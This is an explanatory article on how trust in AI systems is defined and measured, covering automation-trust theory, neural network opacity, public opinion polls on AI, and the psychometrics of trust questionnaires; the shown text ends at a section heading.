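# Trust in AI systems: how it is measured and whether it should follow reliability

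## What trust, reliance, reliability and opacity mean

Research on trust in AI systems examines how willing people are to count on a machine's output, what they do with it, and whether the machine's record justifies either. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from older work on autopilots, alarms and factory controllers, and some comes from organisational psychology. Pollsters now also ask the general public about trust in AI, and the answers don't fit well with how the public behaves.

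A woman might consult a chatbot every day about recipes, spreadsheet formulas and letters from her landlord, yet tell a pollster that she can hardly ever trust what AI tells her. Many people are at least loosely like her. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 51 percent of American adults had used AI tools to research a topic, while 21 percent thought they could trust AI-generated information at least most of the time. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at the university, called this a "contradiction".

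Nothing in the description so far shows that she is inconsistent. "Using" a chatbot can mean pasting its answer into a contract unread, or taking a few ideas for dinner, where a bad answer does little harm. She may run the spreadsheet formula and check whether the total is right. Her employer may require her to use the tool. Her behavior would be hard to explain if she thought most of the answers were wrong and still took a dose of medicine based on one of them, with a pharmacist next door. Her answer to the pollster and a log of her visits would look the same in all these cases.

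Trust is related to whether people check what an AI system tells them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment on explanations of AI advice in which one participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Participants with higher trust scores were more likely to follow the advice and made less use of the underlying evidence. The link with evidence use was weak, though (a correlation of −0.29). Trust scores accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in how much people used the evidence, so most of the variation in checking has other sources.

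### Four things that vary separately

Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to count on a system when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system's output or following its advice, whatever the person's attitude to it. Reliability is how often the system gives correct outputs on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. Trustworthiness is broader than reliability and covers the properties of a system, and of the people who run it, that would make trust in it well placed.

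The distinction between trust and reliance goes back to *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on automation by Lee and See (2004). They borrowed a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. An operator may trust a controller but not rely on it because she has no time to switch it on, finds that setting it up takes more effort than it saves, or has more confidence in her own manual control.

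Reliance without trust is just as ordinary. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) describe an employee who seems to trust a colleague but cooperates only because he feels safe, since a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. A lack of alternatives can produce the same behaviour. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students doubted AI's competence, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts but relied on them little. The study suggests that trust and reliance had different causes: doubts about AI's knowledge lowered trust in it, while the social side of asking made AI easy to turn to and human experts hard to approach. Interviews can show that this pattern exists, but not how common it is.

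People can trust automation more or less than its reliability warrants. Lee and See recount how pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

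Reliability and trustworthiness are harder to distinguish, because reliability is usually a large part of trustworthiness. Suppose a travel assistant has named the cheapest fare correctly 98 times in 100, but its owner has just decided to sell the top place in its answers to airlines. Its record is no longer a reason to count on it next month. Mayer and colleagues make a related point about predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make anyone willing to risk bringing him any. A tool with a modest record can also be fairly trustworthy. If it is right 70 times in 100, marks uncertain answers and comes from a company that publishes the tool's errors, it may deserve trust for rough work.

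### How trust can match a system's capability

Lee and See describe the fit between trust and a system's capability in three ways. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how far trust attaches to particular parts of the system and particular moments. A person with high functional specificity trusts one function of a system more than another, and a person with high temporal specificity adjusts their trust as conditions change.

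Trust is fully calibrated when it rises and falls with a system's actual reliability, so matching the system's average reliability is not enough. Suppose an assistant gets 95 of 100 translations right and 65 of 100 tax questions, and a user who asks for both equally often expects it to be right 80 times in 100 on either task. Her expectation matches the overall record, but it is too low for translations and too high for tax questions. Her trust therefore lacks functional specificity, and she will make mistakes in both directions. Now suppose the developer releases a version that gets 97 of 100 right on both tasks, and her expectation rises only to 82. Her trust also has poor resolution, because it rose by 2 points when overall reliability rose by 17.

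The example simplifies by treating trust as an expected success rate. Lee and See draw calibration as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, which requires the two to share a scale. But trust is an attitude and has no natural unit. Someone who scores 4 out of 5 on a trust questionnaire doesn't necessarily expect the system to be right 80 percent of the time, so overtrust is harder to detect than to define.

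People who tend to trust automation are not necessarily careless. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a complacency scale to measure people's general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the high scorers caught 53.4 percent of its failures and the low scorers caught 18.7 percent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, and say that the idea needs more work. This is only one odd result, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating a high trust score as a sign of gullibility.

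The field describes errors in how people use automation with two terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997): misuse, which is overreliance on automation, and disuse, which is its neglect or underuse. They also used "abuse" to describe managers and designers automating a job without regard for the people who work alongside the machine. Overtrust can lead to misuse and distrust to disuse, but not necessarily, because people's behaviour doesn't always match their attitudes.

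Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Suppose an alarm catches 99 percent of faults and goes off in 1 percent of the checks where there is no fault. If one check in a thousand involves a real fault, a thousand checks will produce about one true alarm and ten false ones. An operator who learns to ignore this alarm is responding sensibly to the fact that ten of its eleven alarms were false, even though the device is right in 99 percent of checks. Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and missed faults without considering how rare the fault is. Whether the alarm counts as reliable depends on whether we count all the checks or only those where it sounded. The set of cases counted is the reference class of a reliability figure.

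Misuse and disuse describe how someone treats a system as a whole, while recent work on AI advice considers each piece of advice separately. In this work, over-reliance is following wrong advice, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person who accepts everything a highly accurate system recommends will get good results without relying on it appropriately, because she is merely complying and would have accepted wrong advice too.

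### What people base trust on

Mayer and colleagues, writing about people in organisations, reduced a long list of reasons for trusting someone to three: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that lets a person get results in a particular domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the person seems to want to do good to the truster, apart from any personal gain. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A colleague who consistently pursues profit at any cost therefore does not rate highly on integrity if the truster finds that principle unacceptable.

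Their example is a junior employee choosing a mentor. A candidate may know the company thoroughly and keep every promise but have no particular attachment to the junior, who would then be unwise to confess a serious mistake to them. A kind mentor who lacks ability could do damage by telling the wrong people about it. Any of the three can be missing while the others are present. A fourth influence is the trusting person's general propensity to trust, which varies between people and matters most before they know anything about the other party.

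Many questionnaires about machines borrow these grounds. The Human-Computer Trust Scale, for example, asks about competence and also about benevolence, meaning whether the technology seems to act in the user's best interest. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) develops a guide to interpreting the scale's scores. Borrowing these grounds is a bit awkward because Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition to a party that people perceive as acting "with volition", and people probably don't see a biometric payment terminal that way.

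Lee and See sort the information behind trust in automation into performance (what the system does and how well), process (how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it and whether someone is using it as they intended). People also use one kind of information to infer another. An engineer who knows how a system works can estimate its performance in a situation that nobody has tried, and knowing the designers' intent gives some idea of how the system works. Trust based on several kinds of information tends to be sturdier than trust based on one, which can collapse quickly.

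### Why a neural network is opaque

Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, provide little of the support for trust that comes from examining how a program works. By contrast, a conventional program for calculating income tax contains a line that states the threshold for the higher rate. If the line is wrong, a programmer can find it, correct it, and work out which taxpayers got the wrong bill.

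A neural network has no such line. It is a long calculation. Text or an image enters as numbers, and each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes them on. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired one, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, adjusts them all a little, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Any ability the finished network has to answer a tax question is spread across billions of weights that it also uses for everything else.

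A process is opaque to its user when the user does not know or cannot follow the steps that matter. Opacity differs from secrecy, because developers can see every weight in a network and still cannot tell from them what the network will do. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states that developers design the rules of training, not the behaviours that emerge, and that the result is a web of connections "that no human can easily decipher".

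The same work gives an idea of what following the steps would look like. OpenAI's researchers trained small language models while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron (a unit of the calculation) had only a few dozen connections instead of thousands. They then looked for the parts responsible for simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the small circuit responsible for this task, two neurons detected that there was a quotation mark and which kind it was, and a later step copied the kind from the start of the text to the end. The circuit still did the task when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections.

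Someone with that circuit can predict what the model will do with a new string. Nobody has anything close to this for large systems. The models in the experiment were much smaller than the leading ones of the time, and OpenAI acknowledged that even in these models, large parts of the computation remained unexplained.

So developers learn how reliable a network is mainly by giving it questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly, found that how general-purpose models behave is "often difficult to predict, even for developers", and that results on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, cannot by themselves reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. In Lee and See's terms, trust has to rest mostly on performance. Purpose helps less than it does with an autopilot, because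 the developers did not write the network's mechanism, so knowing what they intended is a poorer guide to how it works.

### Whether trust tracks reliability, and whether it should

Testing whether people's trust rises and falls with reliability requires measuring both their trust and the system's reliability on the tasks they had in mind, then comparing the two. The daily chatbot user's answer of "hardly ever" is only a measure of trust. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of AI, concludes that a high or low trust score alone cannot establish good judgment.

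Surveys cannot settle whether trust ought to follow reliability. When Quinnipiac University (2025) published its poll results on trust in AI, Brian O'Neill found them reassuring, a sign of "a healthy amount of skepticism". A year later the results were nearly the same, but his colleague Jaiswal spoke of a contradiction because he was comparing trust with how much people use AI. O'Neill was judging the results against how far AI tools deserve belief, which a poll does not measure.

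Some researchers doubt that matching trust to reliability is the right aim in general. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. She takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool's answer was well placed but did not help her, because path length was the wrong thing to ask about. Benk and Sokol argue that calibrating trust to reliability makes sense when someone can define a correct answer and that definition does not change, and that many real decisions meet neither condition. They accept calibration for well-defined problems, a category that fits translations and tax questions reasonably well.

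Even if every user's trust matched every system's success rate on every task, the question of whether trust should follow reliability would remain. A hospital would still have to decide whether 99 percent is good enough for reading scans, and a patient could still ask whether a success rate is reason enough to believe a diagnosis that nobody can explain.

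## What opinion surveys ask about AI and what people answer

When a hospital uses AI to read scans, a patient depends on the reading, the hospital, the company that built the tool and whoever approved it. Pollsters ask about trust in each of these, and headlines can report any of the results as trust in AI. The answers differ a good deal, so it matters which one the pollster asked about.

### Trust in what AI produces

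Quinnipiac University's interviewers ask Americans how often they feel able to trust "the information generated by AI" and read out four possible answers. In April 2025, 4 percent of 1,562 adults chose "almost all of the time", 18 percent "most of the time", 51 percent "only some of the time" and 24 percent "hardly ever". In March 2026, with 1,397 adults, the figures were 3, 18, 49 and 27 percent. The top two answers together went from 22 to 21 percent. The later poll has a margin of error of 3.3 points, and two polls of that precision have to differ by nearly 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so all of these changes could easily be due to chance.

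Over the same eleven months, the share of adults who had used AI tools to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent, according to trend tables from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Part of the rise may come from a change in the interview. In 2025, interviewers first asked how often people used tools such as ChatGPT, and skipped the list of activities for the third who said never. In 2026, people had to volunteer that they never used AI, and the list of activities was different. Someone who thinks of herself as a non-user might say yes to "researching topics you are curious about" if she remembers reading an AI summary above her search results. But the growth is probably real, because the share still rose from about 55 to 70 percent when people who said they never use AI are excluded.

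Trust in AI output varies with age and with how much people feel they know about AI. In 2026, 26 percent of the youngest adults trusted the output most or almost all of the time, compared with 15 percent of baby boomers. So did 25 percent of people who felt they knew a great deal about AI and 12 percent of those who felt they knew hardly anything. Even in the most trusting group in Quinnipiac's tables, people in households earning over $200,000 a year, only 32 percent did.

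It is hard to say what these people were judging, because the question doesn't specify the kind of information or the tool. "Information generated by AI" could be a cake recipe or a summary of case law, from the best of the paid chatbots or a free one on a shopping site, so each respondent has to decide what it means. The quarter to a third of adults who had never used the tools answered too, presumably from what they had read or heard.

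One Quinnipiac question did specify accuracy. It asked people whether they would rather rely on an AI tool, a human or both to read medical scans if the AI were proven more accurate than the human. Of the respondents, 81 percent chose both, 14 percent only the human and 3 percent only the AI. Brian O'Neill, the Quinnipiac computer scientist, interpreted this wish for a second opinion as a reflection of the low trust found throughout the poll. But caution is natural for a patient and needn't involve distrust, since a doctor may catch some of the AI's errors, and the two together could then do better than the AI alone. The 14 percent are harder to explain, because they chose the less accurate reader. Perhaps they didn't believe the premise, or wanted someone they could hold responsible.

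### Willingness to trust AI systems

The largest study of trust in AI systems comes from the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Of these, 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems, 35 percent were unwilling and 19 percent were neither. KPMG helped fund the study, and the university team ran it independently.

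The 46 percent figure comes from seven questions, each answered on a scale from completely unwilling to completely willing. Some ask whether people would rely on "information or content provided by an AI system". Others ask whether they would share information about themselves so that a system can do something for them, and one asks directly about trusting AI systems. The researchers combine the answers into a score out of 7, where 4 means neither willing nor unwilling. The average was 3.8 in the United States, 3.2 in Finland and 5.3 in Nigeria. "Willing" includes people who are only somewhat willing, so the average US score is close to the cutoff for counting as trusting.

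It is odd to combine willingness to share information with an AI system and willingness to rely on its output into one score, because people answer the two questions differently. For AI in healthcare, 57 percent of people would share information with the system but only 48 percent would rely on its output, and there was the same kind of gap for other uses. Someone who believes everything a chatbot says but keeps their medical history private could get the same score as someone who shares everything and believes little of what it says.

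The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to answer about only one kind of AI. Of those asked about healthcare AI, 52 percent were willing to trust it, compared with 45 percent for AI in general, 44 percent for generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images), and 42 percent for AI used in hiring and promotion. The headline figure is roughly the average of these four, and without healthcare it would be about 44 percent. The four kinds count equally because the researchers made the groups equal in size, although most people encounter chatbots far more often than diagnostic systems.

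Gillespie and colleagues asked separately whether AI systems are trustworthy, and 58 percent said yes. People rated technical ability, such as producing accurate output, higher than safety and ethics (65 against 52 percent). The researchers point out that calling a system trustworthy involves no risk, whereas trusting it does. The 65 percent can be compatible with Quinnipiac's much lower 21 percent, even if the different countries don't fully explain the gap, because a person can "somewhat agree" that most AI applications produce accurate output and also think she can trust that output only some of the time.

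The study found that two-thirds of respondents used AI "on a regular basis", but it counted use every few months as regular. Only 38 percent used it weekly or daily. The share of people who use AI is therefore well above the share who trust it under the looser definition, but below it under the stricter one.

Trust in AI varies widely between countries. In emerging economies 57 percent of respondents were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39 percent in advanced ones. The figure was highest in Nigeria, at 79 percent, and lowest in Finland and Japan, at between 25 and 28 percent. Differences in reliability are unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points, because much the same chatbots are available in Nigeria and Finland, though they may work better in some languages than in others. Expectations about the economy may explain some of it. In Ipsos' survey of 30 countries, *Conflicting Global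 Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, the countries where people were most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those where people most expected it to benefit their economy.

### Trust in companies and their leaders

In a poll released in September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans how much trust they have in the leaders of AI companies. Three percent said a lot, 21 percent said some, 29 percent said not so much and 45 percent said none at all. The 24 percent who said "a lot" or "some" is close to the 21 percent who trust AI's output most or almost all of the time.

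Quinnipiac's results for trust in the leaders of AI companies and trust in AI output look similar mostly because of how it grouped the answers. It counted people with "some" trust in the leaders as trusting, but people who trust the output "only some of the time" as distrustful. In the lowest categories, which are easier to compare, 45 percent had no trust at all in the leaders and 27 percent thought they could hardly ever trust the output. Americans seem to trust the people who run the companies less than the companies' products.

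In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 5 percent of respondents said that the people and organizations leading AI development represented their interests, 47 percent said they did not, and 46 percent said they didn't know enough to say. A year earlier, 37 percent had said they did not. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 64 percent said the developers did not represent them, compared with 29 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. Most of the less knowledgeable group declined to give a view, so this difference doesn't show that learning about AI turns people against the industry.

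Commercial pollsters ask about companies in other ways. Ipsos found that 48 percent of people across its 30 countries trusted that companies using AI would keep their data safe. The polling firm Morning Consult measures what it calls "AI trust" mainly by asking whether people trust particular AI brands "to do the right thing" (Laughlin, 2026, *AI Trust Report 2026*). In the terms that Mayer and colleagues used for trust between people, this question is about benevolence and integrity and has little to do with ability. Someone could have good reasons to consider a company greedy and its chatbot excellent.

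### Trust in institutions that use or regulate AI

Ipsos also found that 54 percent of people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, and concluded that people are more likely to trust governments than business on AI. The comparison is rather loose, because the question about government was about regulation and the one about companies was about personal data. Gillespie and colleagues asked the same question about several institutions, which was whether they would develop and use AI in the public's interest. People had high confidence in universities, research bodies and healthcare institutions, and generally less in government. Confidence in big technology companies was lower in advanced economies and high in emerging ones.

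In the researchers' statistical model, the strongest predictor of trust in AI systems was a combination of confidence in institutions and a belief that current laws are adequate. The researchers warn that they cannot tell from their data which causes which. People may trust AI because they think the law protects them, or they may be content with the law because they already trust AI.

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. People could give that answer whether or not they distrust the regulator. Some may have great faith in what a regulator could do, while others may think Washington has regulated AI badly and always will.

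People's comfort with AI also seems to depend on what an institution uses it for. In an April 2025 Quinnipiac University poll, 53 percent of people were comfortable with police using AI tools to help identify suspects, but only 30 percent were comfortable with companies using them to screen job applicants, 27 percent with banks using them to screen loan applications and 23 percent with insurers using them to screen health claims. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, suggested that people may see police work as protecting society, while the other uses affect them personally. A loan applicant also has more to lose from an error than someone who never expects to be a suspect. Both explanations could hold even if people thought the tools were equally accurate in every use.

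### Why concern about AI is not distrust of it

Many well-known poll results about AI come from questions about something other than trust. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) brought together five American surveys for the website Our World in Data. In one, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned or more excited. Fifty-two percent were more concerned and 9 percent more excited. In another, Quinnipiac asked whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 55 percent answered more harm and 34 percent more good. These questions were about concern and harm, but Roser ends with advice for an industry that "wants to earn the public's trust", which is a natural step.

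People can worry about AI because they think it works. In March 2026, 70 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs, which it would be unlikely to do if it got most things wrong. Others worry about what people will do with AI. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

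Quinnipiac's polls show that trust in AI's output and expectations about its effects can change separately. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 44 to 55 percent, and the share expecting it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 percent. Trust in AI's output changed by only one point. Some of the increase in expected harm came from people who previously had no opinion, but the answers about harm and trust would still have moved together if both questions measured the same attitude.

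People can be both concerned and excited about AI. Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately in March 2026 and found 80 percent of Americans very or somewhat concerned and 35 percent very or somewhat excited, so at least 15 percent must have been both. These people have no good answer to a question about which feeling is stronger unless the pollster offers a middle option.

### How wording changes the answers

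Pew offers a middle answer, and 37 percent of its respondents chose it. Roser notes that the positive share tends to be smaller in surveys that offer one. It was 9 percent both in Pew's survey and in a May 2026 survey of 3,270 adults by Gallup and Bentley University. Quinnipiac's question about harm and good has no middle answer, and 34 percent chose the positive answer.

Quinnipiac's lack of a middle answer may not account for the whole difference. Among people who took a side, 85 percent were negative in Pew's survey and 62 percent in Quinnipiac's. For the middle answer alone to explain this, about 25 of the 37 percent who chose it in Pew's survey would have had to give the positive answer if forced to choose. That is possible, but the wording probably matters too, because being excited about something takes more than expecting it to do some good on balance.

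Answers about benefits and risks may also depend on the options offered. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites Ipsos figures showing that 59 percent of people across many countries thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Gillespie and colleagues let people answer that benefits and risks were balanced; 26 percent chose that answer, and only 42 percent said the benefits were greater. The two surveys covered different countries at different times, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

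A small change in what a survey question asks about can look like a change of opinion. In April 2025, 59 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more good than harm for "medical advances". A year later, 43 percent said so about "health care". That is a drop of 16 points, compared with only 4 or 5 points on daily life and education, where the wording stayed the same. People may well be hopeful about new drugs but much less keen on a chatbot at their doctor's surgery. Quinnipiac left the medical question out of its trend tables, presumably because the wording had changed.

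Quinnipiac's question about trust in AI's output has no answer between "most of the time" and "only some of the time", so a person who thinks AI is right about half the time has to choose one of them. The word "only" also makes the lower answer sound like a complaint. Someone who expects AI to be right in 70 percent of cases might reasonably choose either, and would be counted in the 21 percent or the 76 percent accordingly.

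All five of Roser's surveys found more Americans negative than positive about AI, though the size of the margin depended on the questions and the possible answers.

### How pollsters find their respondents

Roser included only surveys with probability samples, in which the pollster selects people at random from the population. Quinnipiac calls randomly generated telephone numbers. The other four pollsters used online panels whose members were recruited at random, mostly by post. Anyone can sign up for an opt-in panel, and the results can be very wrong. In one opt-in poll that Roser cites, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3 percent agreed.

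Gillespie and colleagues used online panels from Dynata, a commercial supplier, and matched their samples to each country's population by age, gender and region. They also removed people who answered too fast or failed attention checks, which should reduce careless answers. But matching on these characteristics doesn't correct for others, such as how comfortable people are online. Everyone who fills in an online survey is comfortable enough online to do so, which is a particular problem when the survey is about the use of AI.

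The samples also differ in education. In the Indian sample 87 percent of people had a university degree, and in the Nigerian one 78 percent, compared with 35 percent in Finland. The pattern of differences between countries remained when the researchers accounted for age and education. That is somewhat reassuring, but with about a thousand respondents in India, the check relies on some 130 people without a degree to represent most of the country. The high trust scores of India and Nigeria describe educated people with internet access much better than they describe the general population of either country.

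### Whether low trust contradicts high use

Chetan Jaiswal sees a "contradiction" in the finding that 51 percent of adults have used AI for research while 21 percent trust it most of the time. Even if everyone in the 21 percent has used AI for research, at least 30 percent of adults have done so without trusting it most of the time.

Quinnipiac's 2025 poll gives more detail, because it asked people how often they used AI tools. The figures are percentages.

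| Use of AI tools | Share of adults | Trust output most or almost all of the time | Only some of the time | Hardly ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very often | 16 | 43 | 48 | 7 |
| Sometimes | 25 | 23 | 61 | 13 |
| Rarely | 26 | 21 | 55 | 22 |
| Never | 33 | 11 | 42 | 42 |

In this survey, people who distrusted AI tended not to use it. People who never used AI made up a third of all adults but nearly 60 percent of those who thought they could hardly ever trust it. Gillespie and colleagues likewise found that people who trust AI systems use them more often, with a correlation of 0.48.

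In 2025, about 27 percent of adults used AI at least sometimes but trusted its output only some of the time or less. They included more than half of the most frequent users. Most of this group said "only some of the time", which may be their estimate of how often AI is right. O'Neill, who found such answers reassuring that year, pointed out that chatbots generate text and that their makers did not design them to judge whether it is correct. How good people's estimates are depends on the tasks they had in mind, which the poll doesn't reveal.

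People can also read the question more strictly, as being about how often they could accept an answer without checking it. Suppose a chatbot gets nine in ten legal questions right, but its wrong answers look just like its right ones. A careful user would check every answer. She could say she can hardly ever trust the chatbot and still find it useful, if checking an answer is quicker than finding one herself.

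Gillespie and colleagues offer another explanation. People have more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety and its effects on society, so they use it for the results despite their wider doubts. This helps explain low scores on questions about AI systems in general, but it is less helpful for Quinnipiac's question, which is only about the information that AI produces.

Two-thirds of the employees in the Melbourne study said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. If these were the same people who distrust AI, there would be some reason to call them inconsistent. But they may equally be the people who trust it most, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

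Pressure at work further complicates the relationship between using AI and trusting it. Half of employees felt they would be left behind if they did not use AI. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues had also surveyed in 2022, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67 percent by 2024, while people's average willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0 out of 7. The researchers suspect that experience taught people about the tools' limitations. That would be a healthy decline, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the 2022 survey had no questions about generative AI. The trend in trust therefore leaves out the chatbots that many employees had started to use.

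A few people use AI very often but think they can hardly ever trust what it tells them. They are the clearest candidates for a real contradiction between use and trust. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, they made up about 1 percent of adults, or fewer than 20 of the 1,562 respondents. Including those who used AI sometimes raises the total to about 4 percent, and some of them no doubt check everything, which would be consistent with their distrust.

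## Questionnaires that score trust in a particular system

A poll question about "information generated by AI" leaves respondents to decide which system they are judging. Researchers who study trust more closely usually show people one system, ask them to rate several statements about it, and average the ratings into a score. An airline could use such a score to check whether passengers trust its new booking assistant more than the old one, if the statements do measure trust.

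### How researchers make a trust scale

*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire that measures trust and distrust in medical advice from AI. It defines trust as willingness to follow a piece of advice because one expects it to help, and distrust as avoiding the advice because one expects harm. A language model wrote 60 candidate statements from these definitions. Software removed the ones that were too similar or hard to classify, which left 28. The researchers kept the ten statements that at least nine of ten experts judged relevant. Thirty members of the public then checked that the wording was clear.

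More often, researchers write the statements themselves or adapt them from older questionnaires. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) describes a scale that began this way, with 14 statements on matters such as competence, truthfulness and emotional warmth. The researchers collected 200 responses in a pilot and discarded 73 for failed attention checks.

A larger group then rates a system on each statement. People who agree with "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice" tend to agree with certain other statements too, and the researchers use factor analysis to find a small number of underlying factors that could produce these correlations. Each statement has a loading on each factor, which is roughly how strongly the two are related. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers derive the grouping of statements from the data, while in a confirmatory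 analysis they specify it beforehand and check how closely it reproduces the correlations. In both, they have to decide what each factor means.

The next step is to work out the scale's internal consistency, or how well people's answers to the different statements agree. Psychologists call this the scale's "reliability", which has nothing to do with the reliability of the AI system. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha:

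$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of statements, σᵢ² is the variance of the answers to statement *i*, and σ_X² is the variance of the total score. Suppose there are three statements, each with a variance of 1. If the answers are unrelated, the total has a variance of 3 and alpha is 0. If each person gives all three statements the same rating, the total has a variance of 9 and alpha is 1.

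A scale can have a high alpha even when its statements measure more than one thing. If 12 statements form two sets of six, with correlations of 0.7 within each set and none between the sets, alpha is 0.85. That is above the 0.75 that Kopka and colleagues count as acceptable, although the score mixes two unrelated qualities. A high alpha also does not show that the scale measures trust, since 12 statements about how much people like a chatbot's tone could easily reach 0.95. Asking the same question several times in slightly different words raises alpha too.

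A questionnaire is valid if its score measures trust. To test this, researchers check that the score correlates with things that should be related to trust, such as a general tendency to trust machines, and not with things that should be unrelated, such as how easy the text was to read. They can also make the system better for some participants and worse for others, and see whether the better system gets higher scores.

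### The Trust in Automation Scale

The most widely used trust questionnaire is the 12-statement Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Five of the statements are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Most of the other seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable". People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Many researchers reverse the ratings of the negative statements, so that a 2 for "The system is deceptive" counts as a 6, and then average all 12 ratings.

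The scale has weak support. In the HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of questionnaires hosted by George Mason University, expert reviewers point out that Jian and colleagues did not define trust and reported neither an alpha nor a test of validity. During development people assessed single words, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the finished statements. One of these, "I am familiar with the system", is an odd choice, since people can be familiar with a system they don't trust. Others, such as "The system is reliable", measure a belief about the system rather than willingness to rely on it. Kopka and colleagues object that most existing scales have this fault and so measure how trustworthy a system seems.

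The scale still does fairly well when researchers test it on AI. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath and colleagues (2025) had 270 Americans each read a short description of someone using a self-driving car, an assistant for choosing a phone plan or a medical diagnosis app. The system performed well in half of the descriptions and badly in the other half. Trust scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher when it performed well, a very large difference. A second experiment, with another 270 people, varied the system's integrity, meaning whether it worked fairly and in line with the user's goals. The difference in that experiment was 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations.

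This was not a hard test, because someone who has just read about an app performing badly can rate the statement "The system is reliable" by repeating what she read. A more informative test would compare scores for a system that is right 95 times in 100 and one that is right 90 times, after people have used both for a week.

McGrath and colleagues also asked people whether they would follow the system's recommendation. Trust scores, a general tendency to trust, and personal details such as age and education together accounted for more than 70 percent of the variation in these intentions. In the first experiment, only trust in the system predicted intentions after controlling for the other factors. People's tendency to trust other people was mostly unrelated to their trust in the AI, although many models of trust in automation include a general propensity to trust.

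Twelve statements are too many to put to someone every few minutes during a task, so McGrath and colleagues made a short version from three of the best-performing statements, about being confident in the assistant, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. In two further experiments, with 182 and 180 people, some participants answered the short version and others the full one. Scores on both versions were higher when the assistant performed well and when it showed integrity, and both predicted people's intentions about equally well.

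The three statements have an alpha of 0.97, which implies correlations of about 0.9 between them, so they are nearly interchangeable. None of them mentions integrity, but the score still fell when the assistant lacked it. A low score is therefore a sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the problem.

### Scoring ability and integrity separately

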